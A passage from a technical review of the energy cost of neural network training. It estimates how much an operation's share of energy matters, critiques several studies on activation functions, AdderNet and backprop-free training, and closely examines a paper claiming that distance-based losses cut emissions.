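| Energy for HBM traffic | 11 mJ | 11 mJ |
| Total | 107 mJ | 11 mJ |

The addition takes 1/8,192 of the FLOPs but a tenth of the energy. (For simplicity, the totals leave out static power and traffic within the chip.)

A FLOP count worked out on paper can also miss operations that the chip performs. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so software pads narrow matrices with zeros. When Llama 3.1 8B generated text in very small batches, this padding multiplied the number of matrix FLOPs by up to 64. Running time isn't a reliable measure of energy use either. Karfakis and colleagues measured A100 runs whose times were within 10% of each other but whose energy use per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

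To validate the model, they first compared its predicted activity with the GPUs' hardware counters in 151 training and inference runs, and found an average error of 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. They then compared predicted and measured energy, on A100s only. The average error was 4.4% over 43 training runs on one GPU and 3.0% over 27 on two to eight GPUs, although they had not fitted the model to any of these runs.

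The agreement is good, with two reservations. The measured energy came from the GPUs' own counters, so any sensor error would also affect the comparison. An accurate total also doesn't confirm the energy figure for every type of operation. Vector operations probably account for a small part of a language model's training energy, in which case the total would change little if their true energy use per operation were half or double the figure in the table.

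### From one operation to a whole run

Suppose a part of the training step, such as the loss, takes a share s of the step's energy E. The rest takes (1 − s)E. If a new formula makes that part k times as costly and leaves everything else alone, the step's energy becomes:

E′ = k × sE + (1 − s)E = E × [1 + s(k − 1)]

If one part of a step uses a share s of the step's energy, and that part's energy use is multiplied by k, the step's energy rises by the fraction s(k − 1). Doubling the energy of a part that uses 1% of the total (s = 0.01, k = 2) adds 1%, so a step of 6,900 joules would use 6,969. If the part uses 30%, doubling its energy adds 30%, and the step would use 8,970 joules.

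The rule also means that cutting a part's energy use to zero (k = 0) saves only its share s, so replacing a part that uses 1% of the energy saves at most 1%.

The share has to be measured in energy rather than FLOPs. In the matrix example, a program that did one multiplication and one addition would spend about 9% of its energy but only 0.01% of its FLOPs on the addition. The share should also include the static energy that the GPU uses while that part runs.

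The A100's energy figures give a rough value of the share s for cross-entropy. The smallest Llama 3 model computes a score for each of about 128,000 word pieces at each position in a text. If computing the loss and its derivative moves these scores to or from HBM four times in 32-bit format, the traffic uses about 0.2 mJ per position. The roughly 48 billion FLOPs of matrix arithmetic in the forward and backward passes use about 34 mJ. So s is below 1%, and counting the rest of the step's energy would lower it further. The share is much smaller for an image classifier with 1,000 classes.

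For a whole run, the number of steps matters too. If the new formula changes it from n to n′, then:

run energy after / run energy before = [1 + s(k − 1)] × n′/n

With s = 1% and k = 2, a run offsets the extra energy if it needs 1% fewer steps. With s = 30% and the same k, it would need 23% fewer.

### Activation functions

An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to each number between one layer and the next. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Others, such as tanh and the sigmoid, need exponentials. FLOP counts often ignore all of them. *A Transistor Operations Model for Deep Learning Energy Consumption Scaling Law* (Li, Tsourdos and Guo, 2022) estimates how many transistors each calculation involves and concludes that the operations left out of FLOP counts make up about 5% of the work in convolutional image networks and 15% in fully connected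 ones. These are theoretical shares of arithmetic and exclude data movement. They suggest that doubling the energy used by these operations would add about 5% to 15% to the energy used for arithmetic.

*Power Consumption Variation over Activation Functions* (Derczynski, 2020) compared about 25 activation functions in a small network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. Derczynski ran the trained network on up to 100 million random inputs, on a laptop, a server and two kinds of GPU, and reported that running time often differed between functions by a factor of two or more. He did not measure power, but assumed that it would be similar. Most of his tests covered only inference.

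His timings for 100 million inputs on a GTX 1080 Ti give a more modest picture of the usual choices:

| Activation function | Time | Compared with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | 22.7 s | −32% |
| Sigmoid | 32.2 s | −4% |
| ReLU | 33.3 s | |
| GELU | 33.6 s | +1% |
| Tanh | 35.0 s | +5% |
| Tanhshrink | 48.3 s | +45% |
| Softsign | 57.2 s | +72% |

The four commonly used activation functions are within 9% of one another. On this card, tanh was only slightly slower than ReLU, although Derczynski expected functions like tanh to be slow because a GPU has few of the special units that compute them. The slow functions were tanhshrink and softsign, which PyTorch, the software he used, computes in several separate passes over the data, so memory traffic is a more likely cause of their slowness than difficult arithmetic.

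Derczynski also reports an 11-fold gap on this GPU with 10,000 inputs, but it depends on one timing that looks like a glitch. RReLU, a randomised version of ReLU, took about eight times as long with 10,000 inputs as it did with 1,000 or 100,000.

In the table, the network took 33.3 seconds with ReLU and 22.7 seconds without any activation function, so ReLU's share of the running time, s, was about 32%. Softsign took 3.2 times as long as ReLU, which by the share rule gives a 72% increase for the whole network.

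A share that large is unlikely in a big language model. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, note that the work of matrix multiplication grows with the square of a layer's width, while the work of activation functions and normalisation grows only in proportion to the width. For each position in the text, one feed-forward block in GPT-3 multiplies by two matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers, which takes about 2.4 billion FLOPs, and applies its activation function to 49,152 numbers.

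The number of training steps can affect total energy use more than the energy used per step. Derczynski trained the same kind of network with different activation functions to recognise handwritten digits on a server CPU, aiming for 90% accuracy. With some functions, the network had not reached that target after 100 passes through the data. The identity function was fastest, which reflects how easy the task was more than how activation functions compare.

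### Replacing multiplications with additions

If multiplication costs three or four times as much as addition, a network without multiplications ought to save energy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed one in *AdderNet*. An ordinary convolutional layer measures how well a patch of the image matches a filter by multiplying the inputs x by the weights w and adding the products. AdderNet adds up the differences instead:

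ordinary layer: y = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ  AdderNet: y = −Σᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ|

A ResNet-50 built this way reached 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, compared with about 76% for the original.

On the 45-nanometre figures for 16-bit integers, one multiplication and one addition use 0.80 pJ, while two additions use 0.36 pJ, or 55% less. AdderNet, which replaces multiplication with subtraction, doesn't get this saving on ordinary GPUs, because their matrix units can compute only products and it has to run on the vector units. By TokenJoule's figures, the multiplication and addition for one weight use 1.4 pJ on an A100's matrix units, while AdderNet's subtraction and addition use about 26 pJ on the vector units, about 18 times as much. The chip would also still have to fetch the same weights and inputs.

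The comparison is closer on older GPUs without matrix units, which perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, whereas AdderNet needs two instructions. Arafa and colleagues found that the combined instruction used only slightly more energy than a plain addition on the Titan V, which would mean AdderNet uses more energy overall. On the GTX 1080 Ti, the combined instruction used ten times as much energy as an addition, which would favour AdderNet, but the difference disappeared when they switched off the compiler's optimisations, so it is weak evidence. AdderNet does save energy on chips designed with adders in place of multipliers, but on a standard GPU it will probably use more energy than a conventional network.

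### Training without a backward pass

Backpropagation, the standard training method, must keep every layer's outputs in memory until the backward pass uses them. Several newer methods train each layer with its own local signal, and their proponents have argued, mostly from FLOP counts, that this saves energy. Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, tested three of them in almost 1,000 runs on A100 GPUs. Two used several times as much energy as backpropagation, 4.1 to 6.3 times for Forward-Forward and 3.0 to 7.1 times for Cascaded Forward.

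The third, Mono-Forward, trains one layer at a time. Each layer has its own small output head and cross-entropy loss, and no derivatives pass between layers. Spyra and Dzwinel compared it with backpropagation on small fully connected networks, once with both methods making about the same number of passes through the training data and once with each training until early stopping.

| Mono-Forward compared with backpropagation | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
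|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same passes: GPU energy | −2.2% | −4.3% | −19.9% | −12.5% |
| Same passes: accuracy (points) | −0.22 | −0.49 | −1.11 | +0.02 |
| Until early stopping: GPU energy | 3.6× | 4.0× | 3.2× | 3.8× |
| Until early stopping: accuracy (points) | +0.19 | +0.01 | +3.90 | +5.04 |

The savings of 12.5% and 19.9% are for the larger networks, which had about 14 million weights. Running time was nearly the same for both methods, so the savings came from lower power, which averaged 63 watts, compared with 72 to 77 for backpropagation. An A100 of this type can draw 400 watts, but it was idle for most of these tests, and backpropagation kept it busy only 11.5% of the time on average. Most of the power therefore went to keeping the chip on, and Spyra and Dzwinel expect the gap to narrow on a smaller or busier GPU.

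The lower half of the table follows from the rule for whole runs. On CIFAR-10, Mono-Forward used 0.80 times as much energy per pass as backpropagation but needed about four times as many passes, so it used about 3.2 times as much energy in total. It also reached a higher accuracy. Neither comparison measures the energy needed to reach a target accuracy, which would have required recording when Mono-Forward first matched backpropagation's accuracy.

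One of their control experiments tested the effect of the loss alone by keeping backpropagation but giving every layer an additional loss. Up to early stopping, this network used 17% less energy than plain backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and 21% less on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 1.65 and 1.06 points lower. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so the additional losses may not be the only cause of these differences.

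### Parameters, FLOPs and depth

The largest set of measurements of this kind is BUTTER-E, which Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues collected at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and described in *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). They trained fully connected networks on 13 small datasets and recorded the whole computer's power draw once a minute. The networks ranged in size from 32 weights to 33 million and had 2 to 20 layers. About 40,000 runs remained after they removed faulty readings.

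FLOPs alone do not determine energy use. On the GPUs, the energy per training example hardly rose with FLOPs until the network had about one million weights, and only then became roughly proportional to them. Depth had a separate effect on energy use. On CPUs, the median energy per example was 3.0 mJ for networks with two layers and 9.9 mJ for those with twenty.

Tripp and colleagues attribute the bend at one million weights mainly to memory. The L2 cache of their V100 GPUs holds about 1.5 million 32-bit numbers, and beyond that size the chip has to fetch weights from its main memory. They built a formula for energy use from the number of operations, the number of layers and the level of memory that each set of data would fit into. Its average error against measured energy was 2.7% for the GPU runs and 20% for the CPU runs.

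Static power may explain part of the flat stretch. The GPU machines drew at least 374 watts when idle, and Tripp and colleagues did not subtract this. Spyra and Dzwinel's GPU was mostly idle even with networks of 2 to 14 million weights, so a V100 training a network of 10,000 weights was probably idle nearly all the time. It would then use about the same energy per example on a network ten times the size, regardless of cache size.

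Whichever explanation is right, the effect on the energy needed to reach a target loss is the same. Larger networks needed fewer passes to reach a given loss, and up to a point each pass used little more energy. For almost every combination of dataset, shape and depth, the network that reached the target with the least energy was larger than the one that needed the fewest FLOPs. The weights of the lowest-energy network, or the data for its backward pass, were typically just too large to fit in a cache.

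This advice does not apply to large language models. The smallest Llama 3 has eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit format, hundreds of times the A100's 40-megabyte cache. Training on long texts in large batches also keeps a GPU busy. These models are well into the range where energy rose roughly in proportion to size.

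## What happens to emissions when only the loss function is changed?

If the output head and the loss account for a tiny share of each training step, a new loss can save much energy only by reducing the number of steps. To test this, Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, trained image classifiers and language models with various alternatives to cross-entropy and recorded each run's emissions. They conclude that a loss based on cosine distance usually raises accuracy and lowers emissions. Their tables support this for ResNet-50 on small images but not for most of the other combinations, and the paper contradicts itself on language models.

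### The harmonic loss

In an ordinary output head, the score for a class is the dot product of h, the list of numbers that the backbone produces, and w, the weight vector for that class. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replaced this score with the distance between h and w, and replaced softmax with a formula that gives nearer classes a higher probability:

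dₖ = |h − wₖ|

pₖ = dₖ⁻ⁿ / Σⱼ dⱼ⁻ⁿ

L = −ln p(right answer)

The last line is the same as in cross-entropy. The researcher chooses the constant exponent n. If three classes are at distances 1, 2 and 4 and n is 1, their probabilities are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. With n = 2 they are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Doubling all three distances doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor of two cancels.

With cross-entropy, the right answer's probability reaches 1 only if its score is infinitely larger than the others, so the weights tend to keep growing. The harmonic loss gives the right answer a probability of 1 when the distance to the right class is zero, which a network can achieve with finite weights. Each weight vector then ends up near the centre of its class. Baek and colleagues argued that training should therefore converge faster, and that the harmonic loss reduces grokking, a long delay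 between fitting the training examples and doing well on new ones. Fewer training steps would save energy, but they did not measure energy use.

Their recommended exponent n is about the square root of the length of h, which gives 28 for GPT-2. Miller-Golub and colleagues set it to 1 for every network. The difference is large when there are many classes. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,304 word pieces, and all the wrong ones are equally far away. With n = 28, the right one gets a probability of one half if it is 1.47 times closer than the rest, but with n = 1 it would have to be about 50,000 times closer.

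Their code may not have used this formula at all. Two of the appendices describe feeding the negative distances into softmax:

pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

This matches the harmonic formula only if the code first takes the logarithm of each distance, a step the appendices do not mention. Without the logarithm, doubling all the distances changes the probabilities. The language models learned about as well as they did with cross-entropy. That would have been very hard with n = 1, so the language runs probably used the exponential version. The choice of version makes little difference to the energy used per step, but it could change how many steps a network needs.

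### What each distance costs to compute

Miller-Golub and colleagues tested 17 alternatives to the Euclidean distance, many of them variants of one another. The formulas for the four main distances, leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, are:

Euclidean: √ Σᵢ (hᵢ − wᵢ)²

Cosine: 1 − (h · w) / (|h| × |w|)

Bray-Curtis: Σᵢ |hᵢ − wᵢ| / Σᵢ (|hᵢ| + |wᵢ|)

Mahalanobis: √ [(h − w)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − w)]

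For h = (3, 4) and w = (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5. The cosine distance is 0 because it ignores length and the two vectors point in the same direction. The Bray-Curtis distance is 7/21, or 0.33. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the distance is √(9/9 + 16/1), or 4.1.

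Euclidean and cosine distances need almost the same arithmetic as an ordinary head. The squared Euclidean distance equals |h|² + |w|² − 2(h · w), so the chip can do nearly all the work as a matrix multiplication. PyTorch's *torch.cdist*, which computes the distances between two sets of vectors, uses this method by default when either set has more than 25 vectors, but only for the Euclidean distance. Cosine distance also starts from the dot product, which is then divided by the lengths of the two vectors.

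Bray-Curtis has no dot product, so the chip has to subtract every pair of numbers separately, which on a GPU means using the vector units. By the A100 energy figures, a subtraction and an addition on those units use about 18 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition they replace. The same is true of the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences. Miller-Golub and colleagues call it computationally efficient and cite AdderNet, a network without multiplications, but AdderNet's savings depend on chips designed for addition.

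Mahalanobis distance requires the most computation. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image, so the covariance matrix S has about 4.2 million entries. The software has to estimate S and then either invert it or, in the Cholesky version, split it into two triangular matrices. If the code then evaluates the formula separately for every image and class, each evaluation takes 4.2 million multiplications, compared with 2,048 for an ordinary head. For 100 classes, that is 420 million per image. A better implementation transforms the feature vector h once and then computes plain Euclidean distances, which takes only a few million.

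The paper's appendix lists about 0.08 billion operations for a forward pass of ResNet-50 on a 32 × 32 image, which is right for the standard network. But Miller-Golub and colleagues removed the downsampling in two early layers to suit small images, which leaves 16 times as many pixels to process and brings the total to about 1.3 billion. A carelessly implemented Mahalanobis head could therefore add about a third to the operations in the forward pass.

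They nevertheless describe the arithmetic per step as "effectively distance-invariant", reasoning that the head's computation is proportional only to the number of classes times the length of h. This holds for their image classifiers, except with Mahalanobis. By their counts, the head accounts for 0.05% of the forward pass of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. Even if a Bray-Curtis head used 18 times the energy of an ordinary one, it would add less than 1%. The head's share is largest, at 1.5%, in their simplest network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

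### How the experiment worked

The researchers used five image datasets and four networks: a small fully connected network (MLP), a small convolutional network (CNN), ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (PVT). For each combination they changed only the output head, keeping the same backbone, initialisation scheme, batch size, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data order. They also tested five other losses, including focal loss, that keep the ordinary head. They recorded energy and emissions with CodeCarbon, which doesn't count all the power a machine draws, but this matters little when comparing two runs that draw similar power on the same card.

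The image classifiers were trained with early stopping. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 could train for up to 100 epochs, but the run stopped if the score had not improved by at least 0.01% for 15 epochs (the patience). On CIFAR-100, the limit was 200 epochs and the patience was 25. The published emissions, in grams, are therefore for each run rather than for reaching a target score.

Miller-Golub and colleagues retrained the image classifiers with three random seeds for the best losses on each dataset. They plotted 95% confidence intervals for accuracy but gave none for emissions.

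Using identical settings for every loss isolates the effect of the formula, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the best learning rate for one loss may be wrong for another. When Baek and colleagues trained GPT-2, they used a learning rate ten times higher for harmonic loss than for cross-entropy.

### Image classifiers: grams and accuracy together

The table gives the accuracy and emissions of each run, averaged over seeds. "Stable" and "unstable" are two implementations of the same cosine formula.

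| Loss | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CNN, CIFAR-100 | MLP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.3%, 48.65 g | 69.8%, 87.77 g | 38.0%, 1.18 g | 26.2%, 0.85 g |
| Euclidean | 91.9%, 45.88 g | 70.6%, 97.43 g | 24.1%, 1.29 g | 11.9%, 0.59 g |
| Cosine (stable) | 92.6%, 40.68 g | 73.6%, 72.97 g | 25.0%, 1.43 g | not listed |
| Cosine (unstable) | 92.3%, 29.40 g | 73.2%, 71.76 g | 26.0%, 2.12 g | 12.4%, 0.51 g |
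| Bray-Curtis (normalised) | 91.9%, 45.62 g | 65.5%, 106.40 g | 32.3%, 0.81 g | 22.6%, 0.89 g |
| Mahalanobis (Cholesky) | not listed | 62.7%, 138.93 g | 29.3%, 0.73 g | 18.3%, 1.09 g |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 emitted 16% less with the stable cosine loss than with cross-entropy and 40% less with the unstable one, and in both cases it was about 8 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, cosine again gave lower emissions and higher accuracy, while Mahalanobis gave 58% higher emissions and accuracy 7 points lower.

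The difference in emissions between the two versions of cosine loss is hard to explain by the loss itself, since they use the same formula and reach nearly the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training with the stable version emitted 38% more than training with the unstable one. On a dataset of Marathi sign language photographs, training ResNet-50 emitted 54.81 g with the stable version, 33.83 g with the unstable one and 35.41 g with cross-entropy, and all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Depending on the version, cosine loss therefore appears to raise emissions by 55% or lower them by 4% relative to cross-entropy on that dataset.

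The cross-entropy result on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious. Networks of this kind usually reach 93% or more, and this one reached 84.3%. The learning-rate schedule may be the reason. The rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs, and accuracy often jumps when the rate falls. A run whose score stalled for 15 epochs before epoch 30 would have stopped before the first drop. If that happened to some of the cross-entropy runs, a longer patience would have raised their accuracy and probably their emissions. The 8-point gap would then be due more to the stopping rule than to the loss.

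The results differ for the smaller networks, where large emissions savings came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the CNN emitted 38% less with Mahalanobis than with cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 29.3%. The MLP emitted 40% less with the unstable cosine loss, but its accuracy fell from 26.2% to 12.4%. ResNet-50 made the same 40% saving on CIFAR-10, so a comparison of emissions alone would rate the two results equally.

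Runs this small are also hard to measure. On a grid like the US average, half a gram corresponds to about 1.3 Wh. A machine drawing 500 watts uses that much in under ten seconds, and CodeCarbon by default takes a reading only every 15 seconds. In a test by Bouza Heguerte and colleagues, one short training run for a digit classifier came to 0.48 g in one of CodeCarbon's two tracking modes and 0.69 g in the other, and other tools gave figures from 0.14 to 2.53 g. Differences of a few tenths of a gram between MLP runs therefore deserve little weight.

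Miller-Golub and colleagues also add up the emissions across datasets and report that every loss came within about 8% of the cross-entropy total. That total was 181.2 g for the MNIST and CIFAR experiments, and ResNet-50 accounts for 91% of it, so the comparison of totals mostly reflects the ResNet-50 runs.

### When a failed run looks cheap

Because the head's arithmetic is so small, the emissions of an image classifier depend almost entirely on when its run stopped. The clearest evidence comes from the vision transformer on CIFAR-100. One of the additional losses, the confidence penalty, adds a term to cross-entropy that discourages overconfident predictions, and a constant β multiplies that term. With β = 0.1, training emitted 5.26 g and reached 40.0% accuracy. With β = 0.2, it emitted 2.17 g and reached 38.6%. The cross-entropy run emitted 3.67 g, so the confidence penalty raised emissions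 by 43% at β = 0.1 and cut them by 41% at β = 0.2, even though changing β does not alter the number of operations per training step.

The appendix nevertheless describes the vision results as "per-step" savings that should carry over to whole runs. The figures are already for whole runs, since the baseline of 1.18 g for the CNN on CIFAR-100 matches the one in the table above. They include any change in the number of steps, which can't be separated from the change in energy per step using these figures alone.

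With early stopping, a loss function can save energy either because the network reaches its best accuracy sooner or because it stops learning. Suppose ResNet-50 never improves after its first epoch on CIFAR-10. With a patience of 15, the run ends after 16 epochs and uses 16% of the energy of a full 100-epoch run. On CIFAR-100, with a patience of 25, it would end after 26 of 200 epochs and use 13%. A loss that failed completely would therefore appear to cut emissions by more than 80%.

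This is more than a theoretical worry, as the statistical tests show.

### What the statistics can support

Miller-Golub and colleagues compared each of the 17 non-Euclidean variants with the Euclidean harmonic loss using 16 pairs of results, although five datasets and four networks would give 20. Each pair came from training one network on one dataset with both losses. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and checks whether the positive or the negative ones hold most of the high ranks. The tests did not include cross-entropy, so they cannot show whether any loss emits less than cross-entropy.

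Four variants had p-values below 0.05 for emissions, but with 17 variants and several measures, some low p-values will occur by chance. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, the smallest p-value was 0.114, so none of the differences in emissions was significant. The stable cosine loss had a median difference of 0.02 g from Euclidean and an uncorrected p-value of 0.98.

The correction is so strict that 16 pairs may be too few for any difference to reach significance. In the accuracy tests, five variants share the lowest corrected p-value, 0.074, which suggests that 16 pairs can't produce a lower one, even for a loss that did worse in every pair. A lack of significance therefore means that this experiment was too small to tell whether the emissions differed.

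The emissions test has a second problem, which is its sign. According to the caption, the numbers are the variant's emissions minus the Euclidean emissions, so a negative number means lower emissions. The column's title is "Median Impr.", for improvement, which suggests that a negative number means higher emissions. The per-network results can settle which is right. They give emissions for both the Mahalanobis (Cholesky) and the Euclidean loss in eight of the MNIST and CIFAR combinations:

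| Network and dataset | Mahalanobis (Cholesky) | Euclidean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 g | 1.12 g | −0.01 g |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 g | 0.43 g | +0.03 g |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.56 g | 0.52 g | +0.04 g |
| CNN, MNIST | 1.06 g | 1.15 g | −0.09 g |
| MLP, CIFAR-100 | 1.09 g | 0.59 g | +0.50 g |
| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 0.73 g | 1.29 g | −0.56 g |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 31.92 g | 24.46 g | +7.47 g |
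| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 138.93 g | 97.43 g | +41.50 g |

Mahalanobis emitted more in five of the eight listed pairs, including the two with the largest differences. Its median in the test is −0.94 g, with a p-value of 0.004. The ranks of 16 pairs add up to 136, and a p-value that low requires the ranks of one sign to total no more than about 14. The ranks of the five positive differences total at least 25, whatever the other eight pairs look like. If the test used these same runs, the caption must be wrong, and the negative median must mean that Mahalanobis emitted more. The normalised Bray-Curtis loss also has a negative median and higher emissions in five of its eight listed pairs.

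On that reading, only the standard Mahalanobis and standard Bray-Curtis losses had significantly lower emissions before the correction, by medians of 1.80 g and 1.19 g. They also had the worst accuracy, with median drops of 65 and 34 points compared with Euclidean. A classifier that loses 65 points has usually learned almost nothing. The standard Mahalanobis loss is also among the most computationally intensive per step, so early stopping most likely explains its low emissions, though the paper does not list how many epochs each run lasted.

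The same confusion affects the text. In one paragraph about cumulative emissions, the standard Mahalanobis loss is described as the "least sustainable configuration", and in the next as having "consistently lower emissions". The tests support the second statement, but the arithmetic would lead one to expect the first. Measuring the energy needed to reach a target accuracy would have removed the problem.

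The published averages also give a rough idea of how much emissions vary between runs of the same loss. The paper contains two sets of results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Training with the Euclidean loss emitted 97.43 g in the first set, 11% more than with cross-entropy, and 87.73 g in the second, 2% less. All the averages are consistent with two runs in the first set and one more added for the second. For example, the number of dimensions a network's features occupy is a whole number in any single run. Its average is 25.5 in the first set, which requires an even number of runs, and 33.67 in the second, which fits three.

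If so, the third Euclidean run emitted about 68 g, 30% less than the average of the first two, at nearly the same accuracy. That gap is larger than the one between the stable cosine loss and cross-entropy, where the cosine loss emitted 17% less in the first set and 12% less in the second.

### The output head in a language model

Miller-Golub and colleagues also trained a 124-million-weight GPT, a 110-million-weight BERT, a 494-million-weight Qwen model and a larger GPT with 48 layers. They write that the head is lightweight compared with the backbone in all four. This is true of the largest model, but in the smaller ones the head is a substantial part of the network.

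The arithmetic is easy to check. The formulas in *Transformer Theoretical Model*, a programming notebook that estimates the size of GPT-2, multiply out each matrix in the network. For a GPT layer of width d reading a text of T word pieces, the multiplications per word piece are:

layer: 12d² + 2Td  head: d × vocabulary

The study's small GPT has 12 layers and a width of 768, and it processes texts of 1,024 word pieces. Each layer does 8.65 million multiplications per word piece, so the 12-layer backbone does 103.8 million. The head does 768 × 50,304, or 38.6 million, which is 27% of the total. The backward pass increases both counts in the same proportion, so the head's share is the same for the whole training step.

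The Qwen model has a different layer, with three feed-forward matrices and a form of attention that needs less computation. Its 24 layers do about 402 million multiplications per word piece. The same calculation gives 494 million weights, which matches the size the researchers report. The head does 896 × 151,936, or 136 million, multiplications per word piece, which is 25% of the total.

| Model | Backbone, multiplications per word piece | Head | Head's share |
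|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 124M weights | 104 million | 38.6 million | 27% |
| Qwen, 494M | 402 million | 136 million | 25% |
| BERT, 110M | 94 million | 5.8 million | 6% |
| GPT, 48 layers | 1,553 million | 80.5 million | 5% |

BERT's share is low because it learns by filling in masked words, so its head scores only the masked 15% of positions. If the code scores every position and then discards the scores for the unmasked ones, the share is 29%.

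The ordinary head uses 27% of each step's energy, so the choice of distance matters to the energy of the step. If the rest of the step stayed the same, a new head that used twice as much energy would raise the step's energy by 27%, compared with 0.05% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

Even a distance that runs on the matrix units adds some energy use. A Euclidean head takes a square root of all 50,304 distances for every word piece, and the backward pass goes through them again. If that takes four memory transfers, as in the earlier estimate for cross-entropy, it uses about 0.08 mJ per word piece on an A100, against about 0.6 mJ for all the matrix arithmetic in the step. One extra operation on the scores could therefore use about 14% as much energy as the matrix arithmetic.

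The measurements are consistent with this. For the three smaller models, Miller-Golub and colleagues report emissions per 1,000 steps, with cross-entropy baselines of 7.87 g for BERT, 60.36 g for GPT and 75.29 g for Qwen. Almost every distance raised emissions. For GPT, all of them did, with cosine adding the least and Mahalanobis and Minkowski (a general distance formula with an adjustable power p) adding the most. For BERT, the researchers describe cosine's overhead as small, in the low single digits of grams, but one gram is 13% of the 7.87 g baseline and three grams are 38%.

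The Minkowski result also shows how much depends on the code. The language models were trained with p = 2, which makes Minkowski distance the same as Euclidean distance, so the two should have had the same emissions and quality on Qwen. But Minkowski raised emissions substantially more and had better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. The gap in emissions probably arose because the software computed Euclidean distance with matrix multiplication and Minkowski distance with general-purpose powers on the vector units. The gap in quality must come from rounding, numerical safeguards or chance, so a difference in quality between two losses is meaningful only if it is larger than this gap.

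### How many steps a loss has to save

Suppose a new loss uses a fraction δ more energy per step than cross-entropy, and needs n′ steps where cross-entropy needs n. By the rule for whole runs, the new loss saves energy only if:

n′ / n < 1 / (1 + δ)

| Extra energy per step (δ) | Must finish before this step, if cross-entropy needs 10,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | Bray-Curtis head on ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
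| 13% | 8,850 | BERT with one extra gram per 1,000 steps |
| 27% | 7,900 | Small GPT whose head uses twice the energy |
| 38% | 7,250 | BERT with three extra grams per 1,000 steps |

For the image classifiers, δ is close to zero for most distances, so almost any reduction in steps saves energy. For the small language models, the loss has to shorten training by at least a tenth to break even on energy.

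The paper's main text and appendix disagree about language models. In the main text, cross-entropy has the highest emissions in all three models, and the abstract credits cosine losses with reducing emissions, but in the appendix cross-entropy emits the least per 1,000 steps. Both could be true if the runs with distance losses had ended sooner. However, the settings list 10,000 steps for every language model, with a learning rate that declines over exactly that period, and early-stopping rules only for the image classifiers. If all the runs had the same length, n′/n is 1, which is above 1/(1 + δ) for any positive δ, and the GPT run would have emitted about 604 g with cross-entropy and more with any of the distances.

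A misread chart is the likelier explanation. The main text relies on radar plots with one wedge per measure. According to a footnote, the researchers inverted every measure where lower is better, so a larger wedge always means a better result, and the largest emissions wedge belongs to the loss with the lowest emissions. Read that way, the plots agree with the appendix, and training with cross-entropy produced the lowest emissions for a fixed number of steps.

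A distance loss could still reduce the energy needed to reach a target accuracy. BERT and the small GPT reached a given accuracy earlier with harmonic losses than with cross-entropy. For Qwen and the large GPT, the learning curves nearly coincide, so the distance losses would not save energy on Qwen, where they used more per step. The researchers also measure speed as the number of steps a model takes to reach 90% of its final performance. Because this compares each model with its own final result, a loss can score as faster even if its final performance is worse.

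Comparing energy use from any of these curves requires knowing the step at which each run first reached the same loss. In the GPT-2 experiment by Baek and colleagues, both networks trained for 10,000 steps, and the validation loss ended at 3.146 with the harmonic loss and 3.159 with cross-entropy. The harmonic network must have passed 3.159 before the end. If each of its steps used 13% more energy, it would have had to reach that loss by about step 8,850 to save energy.

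## How does the choice of loss compare with other training choices?

A researcher who wants to save energy can change the loss function, train for fewer epochs, pick a smaller network, adjust the batch size or lower the GPU's power limit. Few experiments test these options side by side. An early exception, *Highlighting the Importance of Reducing Research Bias and Carbon Emissions in CNNs* (Badar, Varma and colleagues, 2021), measured 17 techniques, including three loss functions, on one computer with an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti GPU.

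### Three losses for labelling pixels

Most of the loss experiments used segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. The baseline applies cross-entropy to each pixel, and the three alternatives each modify this formula.

Focal loss reduces the weight of pixels that the network already labels well. If p is the probability given to the right class, the loss is:

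L = −(1 − p)² × ln p

At p = 0.9, the extra factor is 0.01, and the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001. At p = 0.1, the factor is 0.81, and the loss only falls from 2.30 to 1.87.

Dice loss measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one, where y is 1 for pixels that belong to the class and 0 for the rest:

L = 1 − 2 Σ py / (Σ p + Σ y)

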